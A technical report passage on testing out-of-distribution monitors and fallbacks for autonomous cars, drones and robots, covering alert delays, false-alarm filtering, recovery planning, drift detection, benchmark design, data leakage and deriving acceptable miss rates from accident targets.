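Suppose the car brakes only after five consecutive alerts, and its camera takes ten frames a second. Up to 0.5 seconds can pass between the moment an object comes into view and the fifth alert, and at 20 m/s the car travels up to 10 m in that time. The four extra alerts account for 8 m of this, because a car that acted on a single alert could still wait 0.1 seconds for the next frame. If the object comes into view 40 m ahead, the full delay leaves 30 m for braking. Braking at 5 m/s², the car hits the object at √(20² − 2 × 5 × 30) = 10 m/s, half its original speed.

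The monitor's computing time adds to this distance. If the monitor takes 0.05 seconds on average but 0.3 seconds in the worst case, it adds 1 m on average and 6 m in the worst case. An engineer who used the average would conclude that 51 m is enough, when the car may need 56 m.

### Waiting for more alerts

The car waits for five alerts to avoid braking for false alarms. Suppose the monitor raises a false alarm on 5% of familiar frames, independently of other frames. If the car acted on every alert, false alarms would trigger the brakes about 1,700 times an hour. With the five-alert rule, they would do so about once every 94 hours.

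But neighbouring frames are not independent. Suppose the overall rate is still 5%, but after a false alarm the next frame has a 90% chance of another one. False alarms then come in about 180 bursts an hour, and about 118 of these last at least five frames. The filter removes only the shorter bursts, about a third of the total, so the car would brake for no reason about every 30 seconds.

Filtering also takes longer when the monitor sometimes misses the object. If the monitor detects the object in 95% of frames, independently from frame to frame, the fifth consecutive alert comes after 5.8 frames on average. At a 70% detection rate, the average is 16.5 frames, during which the car travels about 33 m.

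Developers can't reliably calculate the number of false activations per hour from the false-alarm rate per frame, so they have to count false activations on continuous recordings with the filter switched on.

### The last useful moment for an alert

The last moment when an alert is useful is easy to calculate for a car that can only brake, but harder for a robot arm that is about to drop something. *RESCUE* (2026) proposes a way to estimate it for robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into movements. The method branches off from different points in a robot's run and estimates how often an intervention at each point would succeed. This gives a "recoverability horizon", beyond which an alert is no longer useful.

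The horizon depends on which interventions are available, how the robot carries them out and how much time is left for the task. A car that can also swerve has a later horizon than one that can only brake, so developers would have to declare the permitted interventions before the test. *RESCUE* also penalizes a monitor for alarms that interrupt runs that would have succeeded.

Another approach is to predict failures before they happen. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, combine a detector of current failures with a network that forecasts the result of the robot's next action. They judge the monitor on both accuracy and how early it warns. However, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) notes that subtle changes in the surroundings can cause a robot to fail abruptly and without clear warning.

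*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) warns that the time a monitor spends on diagnosis may cause the collision it is meant to prevent. The survey describes a monitor, RC-NF, that produces an OOD signal in under 100 milliseconds. The robot can then return to an earlier state or replan its task.

### Fallbacks by domain

The right fallback depends on the vehicle and where it is. The table gives some typical options.

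| Situation | Stop | Hand over | Degrade | Replan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car on a city street | Often safe | Safe if the driver has time to react | Drive more slowly | Take another route |
| Car on a motorway | May cause a rear-end collision | Safe if the driver has time to react | Slow down gradually | Move to the hard shoulder |
| Aircraft on approach | Impossible | Possible if a pilot is ready | Use instruments that don't need the camera | Break off the approach |
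| Delivery drone | Can hover while the battery lasts | Needs a remote pilot and a working link | Fly more slowly | Land somewhere else |

Ferreira and colleagues say that the most common response to an alert is to switch to a simpler controller that doesn't use the faulty machine-learning component. This is difficult for vision-based systems, because a simple controller usually can't detect pedestrians without machine learning. Developers therefore tend to choose emergency braking or a handover to the driver. Ferreira and colleagues warn that a handover can be hazardous when the situation needs a fast reaction. A car moving at 20 m/s would travel 100 m if the driver needed 5 seconds to take over.

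Milder responses are sometimes possible. If a network can't determine whether an object is a car or a truck, the system could treat it as a "vehicle", which may be enough for the planner. If fog is the problem, software can try to remove it from the image.

A system may also have more to do after it stops. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot that is carrying a mug when it has to abandon its planned movement. It could put the mug down only if a suitable surface were within reach, and it would then have to check that the area was clear and the mug was stable before continuing. The survey also warns that one fault can stop both the monitor and the fallback from working. For example, a car with a dirty lens can't safely pull over if it needs the same camera to find the hard shoulder. Testers should therefore test the monitor and the fallback together as well as separately.

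*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) sets a fixed order of fallbacks for when a robot has no acceptable action left. The robot first tries a safe stop, then a short reverse manoeuvre, then a new plan, and finally asks a human to take control. The paper proposes reporting how often the robot reaches each step alongside its collision rate, because a robot that is safe only because it constantly stops isn't useful. Availability Cost also measures this loss of usefulness. The order assumes that engineers have verified the braking manoeuvre for every state the robot operates in, which is impossible for an aircraft in flight.

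### AESOP: keeping several escape routes open

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes AESOP, a system that combines a fast detector with a slow language model. The detector converts a description of the scene into a vector and compares it with vectors from the robot's earlier, uneventful experience. If none are similar enough, it raises an alert. The language model then decides whether the robot should continue or fall back to one of several recovery regions, such as another landing site.

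Meanwhile, the planner maintains a feasible path to each recovery region. All these paths share the same first *K* time steps, where *K* is the longest time the language model may take, so the robot can still reach whichever region the model selects. In practice, a drone slows down and descends while it waits, then resumes its flight if the model classifies the anomaly as harmless. In one test with a real drone, an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground triggered an alert, and the model correctly let the drone land as planned.

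Sinha and colleagues simulated 500 drone deliveries. AESOP reached the recovery region chosen by the language model in 100% of them. A planner that ignored the model's delay succeeded in 23%, and a planner that began looking for a path only after the danger was known succeeded in 15%. Sinha and colleagues also prove that reaching the region takes at most one time step longer than the planning horizon, a limit of 4.1 seconds in the simulation.

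The 100% figure measures whether the drone reached the chosen region, which could have been the wrong one. A separate test used written descriptions of air-taxi flights, and both models tested were prompted to reason step by step. GPT-4 called for a fallback in 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones, while GPT-3.5 Turbo did so in 82% and 28%.

The proof also depends on the model answering in time. The simulation allowed 1.5 seconds, based on GPT-4 response times from another paper. When Sinha and colleagues timed the models with step-by-step reasoning, GPT-3.5 Turbo took 3.1 seconds on average and GPT-4 took 18.9 seconds. At its average speed of 2.5 m/s, the drone would fly about 8 m while waiting for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 47 m while waiting for GPT-4. Newer models are probably faster and more accurate, but a developer must still measure accuracy and delay on the same model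 with the same prompt.

### FORTRESS: finding the escape routes in advance

Engineers have to supply AESOP's recovery regions. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) presents FORTRESS, which finds recovery regions during normal operation. It uses a vision-language model to locate places such as empty flat roofs in the camera image, and stores their coordinates. Another model lists general dangers, such as "Near Human" or "High Temperature".

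FORTRESS then compares descriptions of nearby places with these dangers. It treats a place as unsafe if its description is closer to one of the dangers than almost all descriptions from safe operation are. It can therefore reject a place with a person on a ladder, even though people and ladders are harmless separately. After an alert, it only has to plan a path that avoids the unsafe places and leads to a stored site.

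In a simulated city, FORTRESS found a safe path to a roof in more than 90% of cases, and failed when every roof had something dangerous on it. An adapted version of AESOP flew too close to hazards such as a fire engine. Another system kept 4 m away from every object, dangerous or not, and often found no path. These tests began after an alert, so the success rates don't account for missed or late alerts.

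Ganai and colleagues also tested FORTRESS's danger check on data from a walking robot on a construction site. With the best of three text-embedding models, its balanced accuracy (the average of the detection rate and the share of safe scenes accepted) was 90%, compared with 85% for the language model o4-mini. But FORTRESS missed 18% of the dangerous scenes, while o4-mini missed none. With the other two embedding models, FORTRESS's balanced accuracy was 66% and 73%, so a developer should choose the embedding model before the final test.

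A roof stored as a landing site may also be occupied by the time the drone needs it. FORTRESS therefore rechecks the scene during the flight and can switch to another site. It doesn't yet handle moving goals, such as a gap in the next lane of traffic.

### Average times and worst cases

The table shows how long some of the steps took on the drones' hardware, including calls to remote models.

| System | Step | When | Mean (s) | Standard deviation (s) |
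|---|---|---|---|---|
| AESOP | Detect objects | Every cycle | 0.025 | 0.002 |
| AESOP | Convert the description to a vector | Every cycle | 0.028 | 0.005 |
| AESOP | Plan paths | Every cycle | 0.023 | 0.019 |
| AESOP | Choose a fallback (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | After the alert | 3.10 | 0.85 |
| FORTRESS | Find landing sites | Before the alert | 5.82 | 0.13 |
| FORTRESS | Check for dangers | After the alert | 0.011 | 0.006 |
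| FORTRESS | Plan a path | After the alert | 1.28 | 0.55 |

A car at 20 m/s would travel about 26 m in the 1.28 seconds that FORTRESS needs on average to plan a path. Variation in response time matters as well as the average. Sinha and colleagues say that AESOP can comfortably run ten times a second. If its three regular steps ran one after another, they would take 0.076 seconds on average, leaving 0.024 seconds of each 0.1-second cycle. That margin is little more than one standard deviation of the planning time, so some cycles could overrun.

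Hodge and colleagues found that very few papers give run times and even fewer consider worst cases. A mean and standard deviation are useful, but they don't give an upper limit, and neither does the longest time in a test, because a longer one may occur later. Engineers can often calculate a limit for a network that performs a fixed number of operations on dedicated hardware, but not for a remote language model, because the length of the answer and the network connection both vary. For these models, a standard could require a time limit and a default fallback if no answer arrives within it. Sinha and colleagues leave the choice of default to future research.

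### One odd input or gradual drift

A monitor in service also has to detect slow changes. Hodge and colleagues contrast a lighting failure in a warehouse, which a robot must detect at once, with plants growing around an agricultural robot. Each image of the plants may be too ordinary to trigger an alert on its own, so the monitor has to compare batches of inputs with the training data.

One common method is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. It takes a quantity such as the OOD score and measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

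*D* = max |*F*ₙₑw(*x*) − *F*ᵣₑf(*x*)|,

where *F*(*x*) is the share of inputs that score *x* or less, in the new batch and in the reference data. The Cramér–von Mises test instead adds up the squared gaps over the whole range, which makes it more sensitive to many small differences.

With a large reference set, a gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about 1.36/√*n*, where *n* is the number of independent inputs in the batch. Finding a gap of 0.1 significant therefore takes about 185 inputs, and detecting it reliably takes more. Frames from one trip are not independent. If the car contributes one frame per trip and makes ten trips a day, it would take about 19 days to collect 185 inputs, and a fleet of 100 such cars would take less than five hours. For a gap of 0.02, a single car would need more than a year.

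Repeating the test every day at the 5% level would also produce about 18 false drift alarms a year. Control charts, which factories use to monitor quality, deal with this better. A CUSUM chart, for example, computes

*Sₜ* = max(0, *Sₜ₋₁* + *zₜ* − *k*)

and raises an alarm when *Sₜ* exceeds *h*. Here *zₜ* could be the day's average OOD score, in standard deviations above its normal level. With *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5, the chart detects a sudden rise of one standard deviation after about ten days. If the daily values are independent and normally distributed, it raises a false alarm about once in two and a half years. Gradual drift takes longer to detect, because the sum hardly grows until the rise exceeds *k*.

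A drift alarm does not show that the model has become less accurate. In one of the AESOP experiments, Sinha and colleagues used a driving simulator to test a detector based on image vectors. When they removed the test routes from its reference data, its false-alarm rate rose from 5% to 57% because the routes looked new. A model can also become less accurate without triggering an alarm, because no test on the inputs can detect a concept shift, such as a new meaning for an existing road sign.

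### What to log

Only correct labels can show whether accuracy has fallen. Ferreira and colleagues describe a common industry practice of storing large numbers of frames for later labelling, by people, other sensors or other models. Developers can then use them for retraining and for future tests. If they store only the frames that triggered an alert, however, they will never find the OOD inputs that the monitor missed. A log should therefore contain:

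- a random sample of frames without alerts, and the frames before and after each alert;
- the OOD score, the threshold and the time of each step from the camera to the fallback;
- the fallback, the state the vehicle reached, and any failed handover or collision;
- the versions of the model, monitor, thresholds and controller.

Component versions matter because changing one component can impair another. *Towards Safe World Models* recommends checking after each release whether the fallback still works with the new model and whether old failures have come back. Changing a component may also require new approval.

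### What a standard could require now

Developers can already measure the delay from camera to alert on the vehicle's hardware, the false activations per hour, and the success rate and duration of each fallback. Whatever the legal requirements for reaching a safe state, a standard could require developers to report these measurements along with the speed and other starting conditions of each test. It should also require a success rate for detection and fallback combined. If a monitor raises timely alerts for 90 of 100 hazards and the fallback works in 81 of those 90 cases, the fallback success rate is 90%, but the system handled 81% of the hazards.

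Worst-case execution times are rarely available, so a standard could at first require them only for components with a fixed amount of computation. The latest time at which an alert is useful is harder to standardise, because it depends on the simulator and the permitted interventions. To test drift detection, a developer could add known changes of several sizes to recorded data and report how many days or trips the monitor takes to detect each one.

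## Building the test data

A tester needs OOD inputs to measure a miss rate, but nobody can collect a representative sample of everything missing from a vehicle's training data. *OpenOOD v1.5* defines a distribution as OOD if practically all of its probability lies where the reference distribution has almost none. Chinese signs, fallen mattresses and random noise could all qualify for a European traffic-sign network. The definition doesn't determine which of these to test or in what proportions, so the tester has to choose both.

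### How the choice changes the result

*OpenOOD v1.5* describes the goal of detection as minimising the "open space risk". With miss rate *m* and false-alarm rate *f*, this is

*R* = *m* / (*m* + 1 − *f*).

In Humblot-Renaux and colleagues' test of ODIN, this risk comes to about 4% for Tiny ImageNet photographs and 35% for house numbers.

Rankings also change. The table gives the AUROC, in percent, of four detectors in *OpenOOD v1.5*. KNN measures the distance to the nearest training examples, and ASH removes most of the activations in a late layer before computing a score. ViM combines the network's activations with its outputs, and MSP is the simple confidence score.

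| Detector | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | CIFAR-10, far-OOD | ImageNet-1K, near-OOD | ImageNet-1K, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |
| ViM | 88.7 | 93.5 | 72.1 | 92.7 |
| MSP | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |

Among detectors that work on an already trained network, KNN ranked first of 20 on the near-OOD images for CIFAR-10 but 15th of 19 on those for ImageNet-1K, while ASH went from 16th to first. The two tests also used different networks, which may explain part of the change in rankings. But the near-OOD and far-OOD results for ImageNet-1K came from the same network, and there MSP scored 4 points higher than ViM on near-OOD images and 7 points lower on far-OOD ones.

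Learned control agents show the same sensitivity. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, one detector's false-alarm rate at 95% detection averaged 38% across nine kinds of anomaly but ranged from 0% to 94.5%.

### Withheld classes

A tester can leave some classes out of training and use them as OOD inputs. For example, researchers have trained networks on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and tested them on the other four. All the images come from one source, so differences in camera or style don't help the detector, and the test isolates semantic shift.

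*OpenOOD v1.5* argues that splitting one dataset leaves few classes on either side, which makes the test less representative. For vehicles, splitting can also mean testing a different network from the one in service. A tester could withhold cyclists from training, for example, but the network in service must recognise them. Since detection rates can change greatly with retraining, the result is evidence about the monitoring technique but only weak evidence about the product.

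A developer could cheat by choosing classes that are easy to detect as the ones to withhold from training. The test is also invalid if the developer withholds a class such as cyclists by deleting the labels but keeping the images, because the network then learns cyclists as part of the background.

### Other datasets

Borrowing OOD images from another dataset is easier and gives more variety, but datasets differ in more than their content. *OpenOOD v1.5* excludes two once-popular sets because their images contain obvious artefacts that make detection trivial. Some borrowed sets are also too easy. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022) notes that detectors built on several different ideas all had AUROCs above 0.99 when separating CIFAR-10 from images of house numbers. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection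 Using Vision-Language Models* finds conventional benchmarks so saturated that they no longer distinguish recent methods, and proposes harder ones.

For object detectors trained on BDD100K street scenes, *FindMeIfYouCan* takes OOD images from COCO and Open Images, two collections of everyday photographs, and classes them as "farther" than far-OOD. A monitor could pass such a test by distinguishing dashcam frames from everyday photographs, a distinction it never has to make in a car.

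The easiest way to inflate scores on borrowed data is to tune the detector on the test images, as several early methods did. *OpenOOD v1.5* provides separate OOD images for tuning, whose classes do not occur in the test set. Its journal version appeared in October 2024, and researchers, including Krumpl (2026), still use its protocols.

Separate classes may not be enough if the images share a source. Outlier Exposure trains the network on sample outliers, which for CIFAR-100 came from ImageNet. Compared with MSP, it raised AUROC from 80.3% to 88.3% on the near-OOD images but only from 77.8% to 81.4% on the far-OOD ones. One likely reason is that the near-OOD group includes Tiny ImageNet, which is also drawn from ImageNet.

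### Image corruptions

Software can add blur, noise or fog to familiar images in controlled amounts. ImageNet-C, a common test set made this way, has 15 types of corruption at five severities. *OpenOOD v1.5* samples 10,000 images evenly from the 75 combinations.

Graded severity lets a tester look for the point at which a system starts to fail. In *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, Pettersen and Zhu (2026) increase the intensity step by step to find the lowest level at which an object detector fails. An engineer could use this level to define the ODD or to decide when a monitor should raise an alert.

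Testers can also withhold combinations of weather and severity from the training data. *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) does this for detectors that combine lidar with radar. For example, a system might train on light fog and heavy snow, then be tested in heavy fog. This measures whether the detector tolerates unfamiliar weather, the part of OOD handling that needs no alert.

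Corruptions add no new objects, and a fog filter doesn't wet the road or make drivers slow down. Severity levels are also hard to compare across corruption types. For the runway detector, the highest level of noise caused nearly three times as many errors as the highest level of fog.

A developer who knows which corruption filters a test uses can train or tune a detector on them. *Shifting Transformation Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) applied the 15 corruption types to both familiar and OOD images, and two classification-based detectors lost more than 14% in AUROC. A Mahalanobis detector continued to perform well under every type, but it had been tuned using corrupted OOD test images.

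### Inserted and recorded road objects

*Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) describes the Fishyscapes benchmark, which inserts OOD objects into street scenes such as those in Cityscapes. The detector has to find the pixels that belong to these objects. Testers can insert any object they like and know exactly which pixels it covers. But an inserted object may have the wrong shadow or lighting, and the other cars in the scene don't react to it.

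A detector could also learn to find the edges of pasted objects. Testers can check for this by pasting in familiar objects, such as cars, in the same way. If the detector flags those too, it is probably responding to the editing.

SegmentMeIfYouCan uses photographs of real objects. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, by Shoeb and colleagues, reviews results on SegmentMeIfYouCan's Obstacle Track and on LostAndFound-NoKnown, a set of recordings of objects left on the road that excludes objects from familiar classes. Real recordings avoid editing artefacts, but they cost more, and someone had to choose the objects. Once the pictures are public, developers can keep adjusting a detector until its score on them improves.

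*OpenAD* instead looks for unusual objects in existing recordings. Its pipeline, which includes a multimodal language model, found and labelled such objects in 2,000 scenarios from five driving datasets. The pipeline can miss objects that the language model doesn't recognise as unusual. A monitor built on a similar model may miss the same objects, and the test would then overstate the monitor's performance.

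In all these road tests, a score that counts pixels depends mostly on near objects, because a mattress covers about a sixteenth as many pixels at 80 m as at 20 m. A vehicle standard should therefore require separate results for each range of distances.

### The AST 2026 benchmark for driving systems

A unified benchmark for driving systems, presented in April 2026 at the software-testing conference AST, compares nine detectors from four families. Two of the families, distance and reconstruction, appeared earlier in this report. The third, density detectors, estimates how probable an input is given the training data. The fourth uses generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce images like those in the training data.

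The benchmark automatically makes OOD images by applying three weather transformations and four adversarial attacks to simulated and real driving images. It reports AUROC, AUPR, inference time, and F1 at five thresholds. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), so, like AUPR, it depends on the share of OOD images in the test set.

Distance-based detectors performed best and most consistently, followed closely by density-based detectors. Reconstruction and GAN-based detectors varied more, particularly under attacks and complex changes. These results are useful to car developers because much of the earlier driving research tested only reconstruction detectors.

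However, all seven OOD conditions alter existing images without adding unfamiliar objects. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, where OOD images show new classes, a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 55.4% on the near-OOD images for ImageNet-1K, hardly better than guessing. A developer concerned about unfamiliar objects on the road, such as mattresses, would learn more from Fishyscapes or SegmentMeIfYouCan.

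The benchmarks also treat bad weather differently. The AST benchmark gives credit for an alert on an image with added bad weather. *OpenOOD v1.5* has a "full-spectrum" test that counts corrupted images as ID, so the same alert would be a false alarm. Neither rule suits a car whose ODD includes light rain but excludes heavy rain, because the correct label depends on how heavy the rain is.

Results for adversarial images depend on the attacks selected. *AD²* (2026) examined three attacks on driving systems. Features partly separated images produced by a blur-based attack from clean images, but images from the other two attacks were thoroughly mixed with clean ones. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024) lists 16 detectors from the OpenOOD suite and reports even partial robustness to adversarial attacks for only two, both based on the Mahalanobis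 distance.

### Simulated scenarios and the PRISSMA project

A simulator can test the whole system, including the fallback, in situations too dangerous to stage. Engineers describe scenarios at three levels. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as a pedestrian stepping out between parked cars. A logical scenario gives each parameter a range and a distribution, and a concrete scenario gives each parameter a single value.

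Simulation leaves out whatever its makers did not model. Its images also differ from real ones, so a monitor trained on real roads might treat every simulated frame as OOD and appear to detect every OOD input. Testers should therefore measure the false-alarm rate on ordinary simulated scenes first. Developers can also inflate their results by choosing narrow parameter ranges.

In *Tests and Audit Requirements*, a report from the French autonomous mobility safety project PRISSMA (April 2021 to April 2024), Régnier, Girard-Satabin and colleagues want any approval scheme to state how it divides verification between audits, simulation, controlled tests and open roads, and to justify whatever it excludes. They give the example of the Paris2Connect trial, which listed roundabouts as outside the ODD because the test track didn't have one. Without that explanation, someone reading the ODD might think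 the exclusion came from a safety analysis.

Régnier and colleagues discuss several ways to cover the space of scenarios. Metamorphic testing changes a scenario in a way that has a known effect on the correct answer. For instance, a pedestrian is still there after software adds rain to the picture, so nobody has to label it again. Border analysis looks for the boundary between parameter values where the system works and those where it fails.

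A third approach starts with a formal model of the car, the map and other moving objects. Software derives all scenarios in the model that fit a stated test purpose and runs them in a simulator connected to the car's perception component. It then checks the recorded runs against formal requirements and estimates reliability. The tests are limited to what the model contains, so they won't include mattresses if the model doesn't.

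### Edge cases generated on a laptop

Random test scenarios seldom include rare and difficult cases. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios for Safety Assurance* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, October 2026) uses language models to look for them. The framework runs on a single laptop, so developers don't have to send safety data to an outside company.

One language model generates scenarios as structured text from a description of the ODD and the system's requirements. A different model critiques the scenarios, and the first revises them. A simulator then runs each scenario 50 times. If the robot succeeds in 45 runs or fewer, collides more than 24 times or reaches less than 75% of its targets on average, the software prompts for similar scenarios. Otherwise, it prompts for different ones.

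Hodge, Paterson and Alexander tested a simulated robot that had to visit numbered tiles around a circular room in order while avoiding obstacles. They compared its performance in 512 generated scenarios with its performance in two sets of 512 random ones. The robot succeeded in 82.0% of runs in one random set and 79.6% in the other. It succeeded less often and had more collisions in the generated set.

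The comparison is flawed because the generator usually used the maximum of ten obstacles and 20 tiles, while the random sets varied both numbers. The extra failures may therefore be due largely to clutter. A fairer baseline would place ten obstacles and 20 tiles at random. Some generated scenarios also had more than the ten obstacles allowed, so failures in them fall outside the stated limits.

The written descriptions helped explain failures. Two of the three scenarios with the lowest rewards had a dense cluster of obstacles near the robot's starting point. In one of them, the robot collided 144 times in 50 runs. A revised version, meant to clear a path, reduced collisions to 89 but increased timeouts from 2 to 15.

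The generated scenarios covered less of the room than the random ones, and the framework has no absolute measure of coverage. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander therefore recommend using both generated and random scenarios. A test set designed to find failures also can't show how often failures will occur in service. The experiment didn't include an OOD monitor, but a developer could use the same method to look for situations in which a monitor gives no warning before a collision.

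### Measuring coverage of the ODD

Suppose a car's ODD covers three kinds of weather, two kinds of lighting and two kinds of road, which gives 12 combinations. The table shows how an invented test set of 1,000 trips might be spread across them.

| Weather | City, day | City, night | Motorway, day | Motorway, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 400 | 120 | 300 | 60 |
| Rain | 60 | 15 | 30 | 0 |
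| Fog | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The developer could report any of four coverage figures for this set:

- 100% of single conditions, because every kind of weather, light and road occurs at least once.
- 94% of pairs, because 15 of the 16 possible pairs occur and only fog at night is missing.
- 75% of full combinations, because nine of the 12 cells have at least one trip.
- 50% of full combinations with at least 30 trips.

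An average miss rate can hide poor detection in some conditions. If each trip includes one OOD object and the monitor misses 2% of them in clear weather, 5% in rain and 40% in fog, its overall miss rate can still be only 2.9% when most trips are in clear weather. The developer could lower it further by adding more clear-weather trips to the test data.

Testing every combination of parameter values quickly becomes impractical. Ten parameters with three values each have 59,049 combinations but only 405 pairs of values. A standard could require the test data to cover every pair, plus every combination of the few parameters that the hazard analysis identifies as dangerous together. The number of trips needed in each cell has to be worked out statistically.

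A grid also covers only the parameters that someone wrote down. A test set could fill all 12 cells without including a mattress, even though a mattress could lie in any of them. Coverage of the ODD and coverage of unfamiliar objects therefore need separate figures.

### Leakage between training and test data

Leakage occurs when information about the test data reaches the model or its developers before the test. In driving data, the usual cause is near-duplicate frames. Suppose a developer randomly assigns 80% of the frames from a ten-frame-a-second video to training and 20% to testing. The chance that both neighbours of a test frame are also in the test set is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so 96% of test frames have at least one neighbour in the training set, recorded a tenth of a second earlier or later. At 20 m/s, the car moves only 2 m in that time.

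If frames from the same trip fall on both sides of the data split, the in-distribution test frames look more familiar to the detector than frames from a new trip would, so the test understates the false-alarm rate. The effect can be large, as the AESOP detector's false alarms on unfamiliar routes showed. Developers should keep each trip on one side of the split, and preferably each route, since a car may pass the same junction every day.

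OOD test data can also leak into training. In the first version of OpenOOD, classes used as sample outliers in training overlapped with the OOD test classes, which turned detection into ordinary classification. Familiar objects can also end up among the OOD images. For its CIFAR-10 test, *OpenOOD v1.5* removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365, a set of scenes, because their content overlapped with the familiar classes.

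Foundation models are trained on very large general datasets before a developer adapts them, which makes leakage harder to rule out. CLIP, for example, was trained on pictures and captions from the web, which probably included Chinese traffic signs. A monitor built on CLIP may flag a Chinese sign because of that training. This helps on the road, but the test then doesn't show how the monitor responds to objects that weren't in the training data. If the model's maker doesn't publish that data, nobody else can check it for leakage. A test laboratory can reduce the risk by photographing new objects after the model's training ended and keeping the pictures unpublished.

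### What a standard could specify

A standard can't list every OOD input, but it could list the kinds of change that a test set must include. In their 2025 review, Hodge and colleagues trace covariate shift to causes such as system faults, changes in the environment and biased sampling. Their examples include a Fahrenheit temperature reading that the software treats as Celsius, which no image benchmark would cover. The table shows how a taxonomy could build on these causes, with a severity scale for each kind of change.

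| Kind of change | Example | Possible severity scale |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Fog | Visibility in metres |
| Sensor fault | Dirty lens | Share of the lens covered |
| Software fault | Wrong unit | Size of the error |
| Unfamiliar object | Mattress on the road | Size and distance in metres |
| Rare combination | Low sun on a wet motorway | Frequency in the training data |
| Deliberate attack | Altered road sign | Share of the sign altered |

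Physical units are better than levels from 1 to 5 because engineers can compare them with the ODD and real measurements. Developers who use artificial fog should check it against photographs taken at a known visibility. They should keep results separate for each kind of change.

Each test item should have a provenance record. The record should include the place, date, sensor and trip; whether the image is real, edited or simulated; and the software and settings that produced any changes. It should also include who labelled the item and any earlier publication or use for training or tuning. For generated scenarios, it should include the language models, their versions and their instructions.

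An independent laboratory should keep part of the test set sealed. Developers would know the taxonomy and the number of items of each kind, but would not see the items. The standard should also limit the number of attempts. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a monitor that all have a true miss rate of 10%, and the laboratory tests each on 200 OOD objects. If their errors are independent, the lowest measured miss rate will be about 6% by chance.

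Test data is hard to keep sealed if a monitor sends images to a remote language model, because the company that runs the model receives them. The laboratory would need a local copy of the model or a binding agreement that the company will delete the images. The laboratory should also replace sealed items regularly and publish the old ones, so that developers can study their systems' failures and outsiders can check the labels.

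## Statistical evidence and acceptance thresholds

A laboratory with a sealed test set still needs to know what miss rate the monitor must achieve and how many test items it takes to show this. A regulator could derive the required miss rate from an accident rate that the public will tolerate. If the test items are independent, the laboratory can then calculate how many it needs using standard statistics.

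### From an accident rate to a miss rate

Safety standards set failure probabilities for whole safety functions but not for software. In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases*, Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) explain that software in the same state always gives the same output for the same input, so it does not fail at random. They argue that a failure probability still makes sense for a machine-learning component, because some faults very probably remain and testers can estimate how often real-world inputs trigger one.

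Call a model error hazardous if it would cause an accident unless something intervened. Let *λ* be the number of OOD encounters per hour and *e* the share of them in which the model makes a hazardous error. Let *m* be the share of those errors that the monitor misses, and *f* the share of correct alerts after which the fallback fails. The expected number of accidents per hour is then

*A* = *λe*(*m* + (1 − *m*)*f*).

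In this example with invented numbers, a car encounters an OOD input once every 100 hours, and its model makes a hazardous error on 10% of these inputs. Without a monitor, the car would have an accident about every 1,000 hours. If the tolerable rate is one accident per 100,000 hours, the monitor and fallback together can leave at most 1% of the hazardous errors unhandled. If the fallback fails 0.5% of the time, the monitor's miss rate *m* can be at most about 0.5%.

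The fallback's failures alone can use up the whole allowance for unhandled errors. If the fallback failed 1% of the time, even a perfect monitor would only just meet the target. If the car also had an OOD encounter every 20 hours, only 0.2% of hazardous errors could go unhandled, so the system would miss the target even with a perfect monitor.

The formula also leaves out the harm from unnecessary fallbacks. If the car brakes for no reason once every 100 hours, and one in 10,000 of these stops causes a rear-end collision, that adds one accident per million hours, a tenth of the allowance.

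Kläs and colleagues mention two ways to choose the tolerable rate. Under minimum endogenous mortality, a new technology may add only slightly to the death rate of the age group least likely to die. Under a positive risk balance, the system must do less harm than what it replaces, such as human drivers. ISO 21448 uses validation targets for a similar purpose.

The error share *e* should also allow for more than the errors seen in testing. *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (2020) adds failures of the computer that runs the model and a generalisation bound, which is an upper limit on how much worse the model may do on new data. EASA also asks for generalisation bounds.

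### When model errors and monitor misses coincide

In the formula, *m* is the miss rate among hazardous errors, but laboratories usually measure the miss rate over all OOD inputs. The two rates are equal only if the monitor is no more likely to miss an input when the model gets it wrong.

Suppose the monitor misses five of 1,000 OOD inputs, or 0.5%, and the model makes hazardous errors on 100 of the 1,000. If misses and errors are independent, the monitor should miss about 0.5% of the errors, and the car just meets its target. But if all five misses are among the 100 errors, *m* is 5% and the accident rate is 5.5 per 100,000 hours, more than five times the limit.

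If the correlation is unknown, the only safe assumption is that *m* could be as high as the overall miss rate divided by *e*, so the overall miss rate would have to be 0.05% instead of 0.5%.

The monitor's misses and the model's errors are likely to coincide when the two share a camera or when the monitor uses the model's activations. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) notes that IEC 61508, a general standard for functional safety, requires sufficient independence between a component and its safety monitor. Engineers must analyse failures that could affect both and remove their causes. They can then treat the machine-learning component as unrelated to safety and apply its original safety requirements to the monitor. An OMS monitor would have difficulty meeting the independence requirement.

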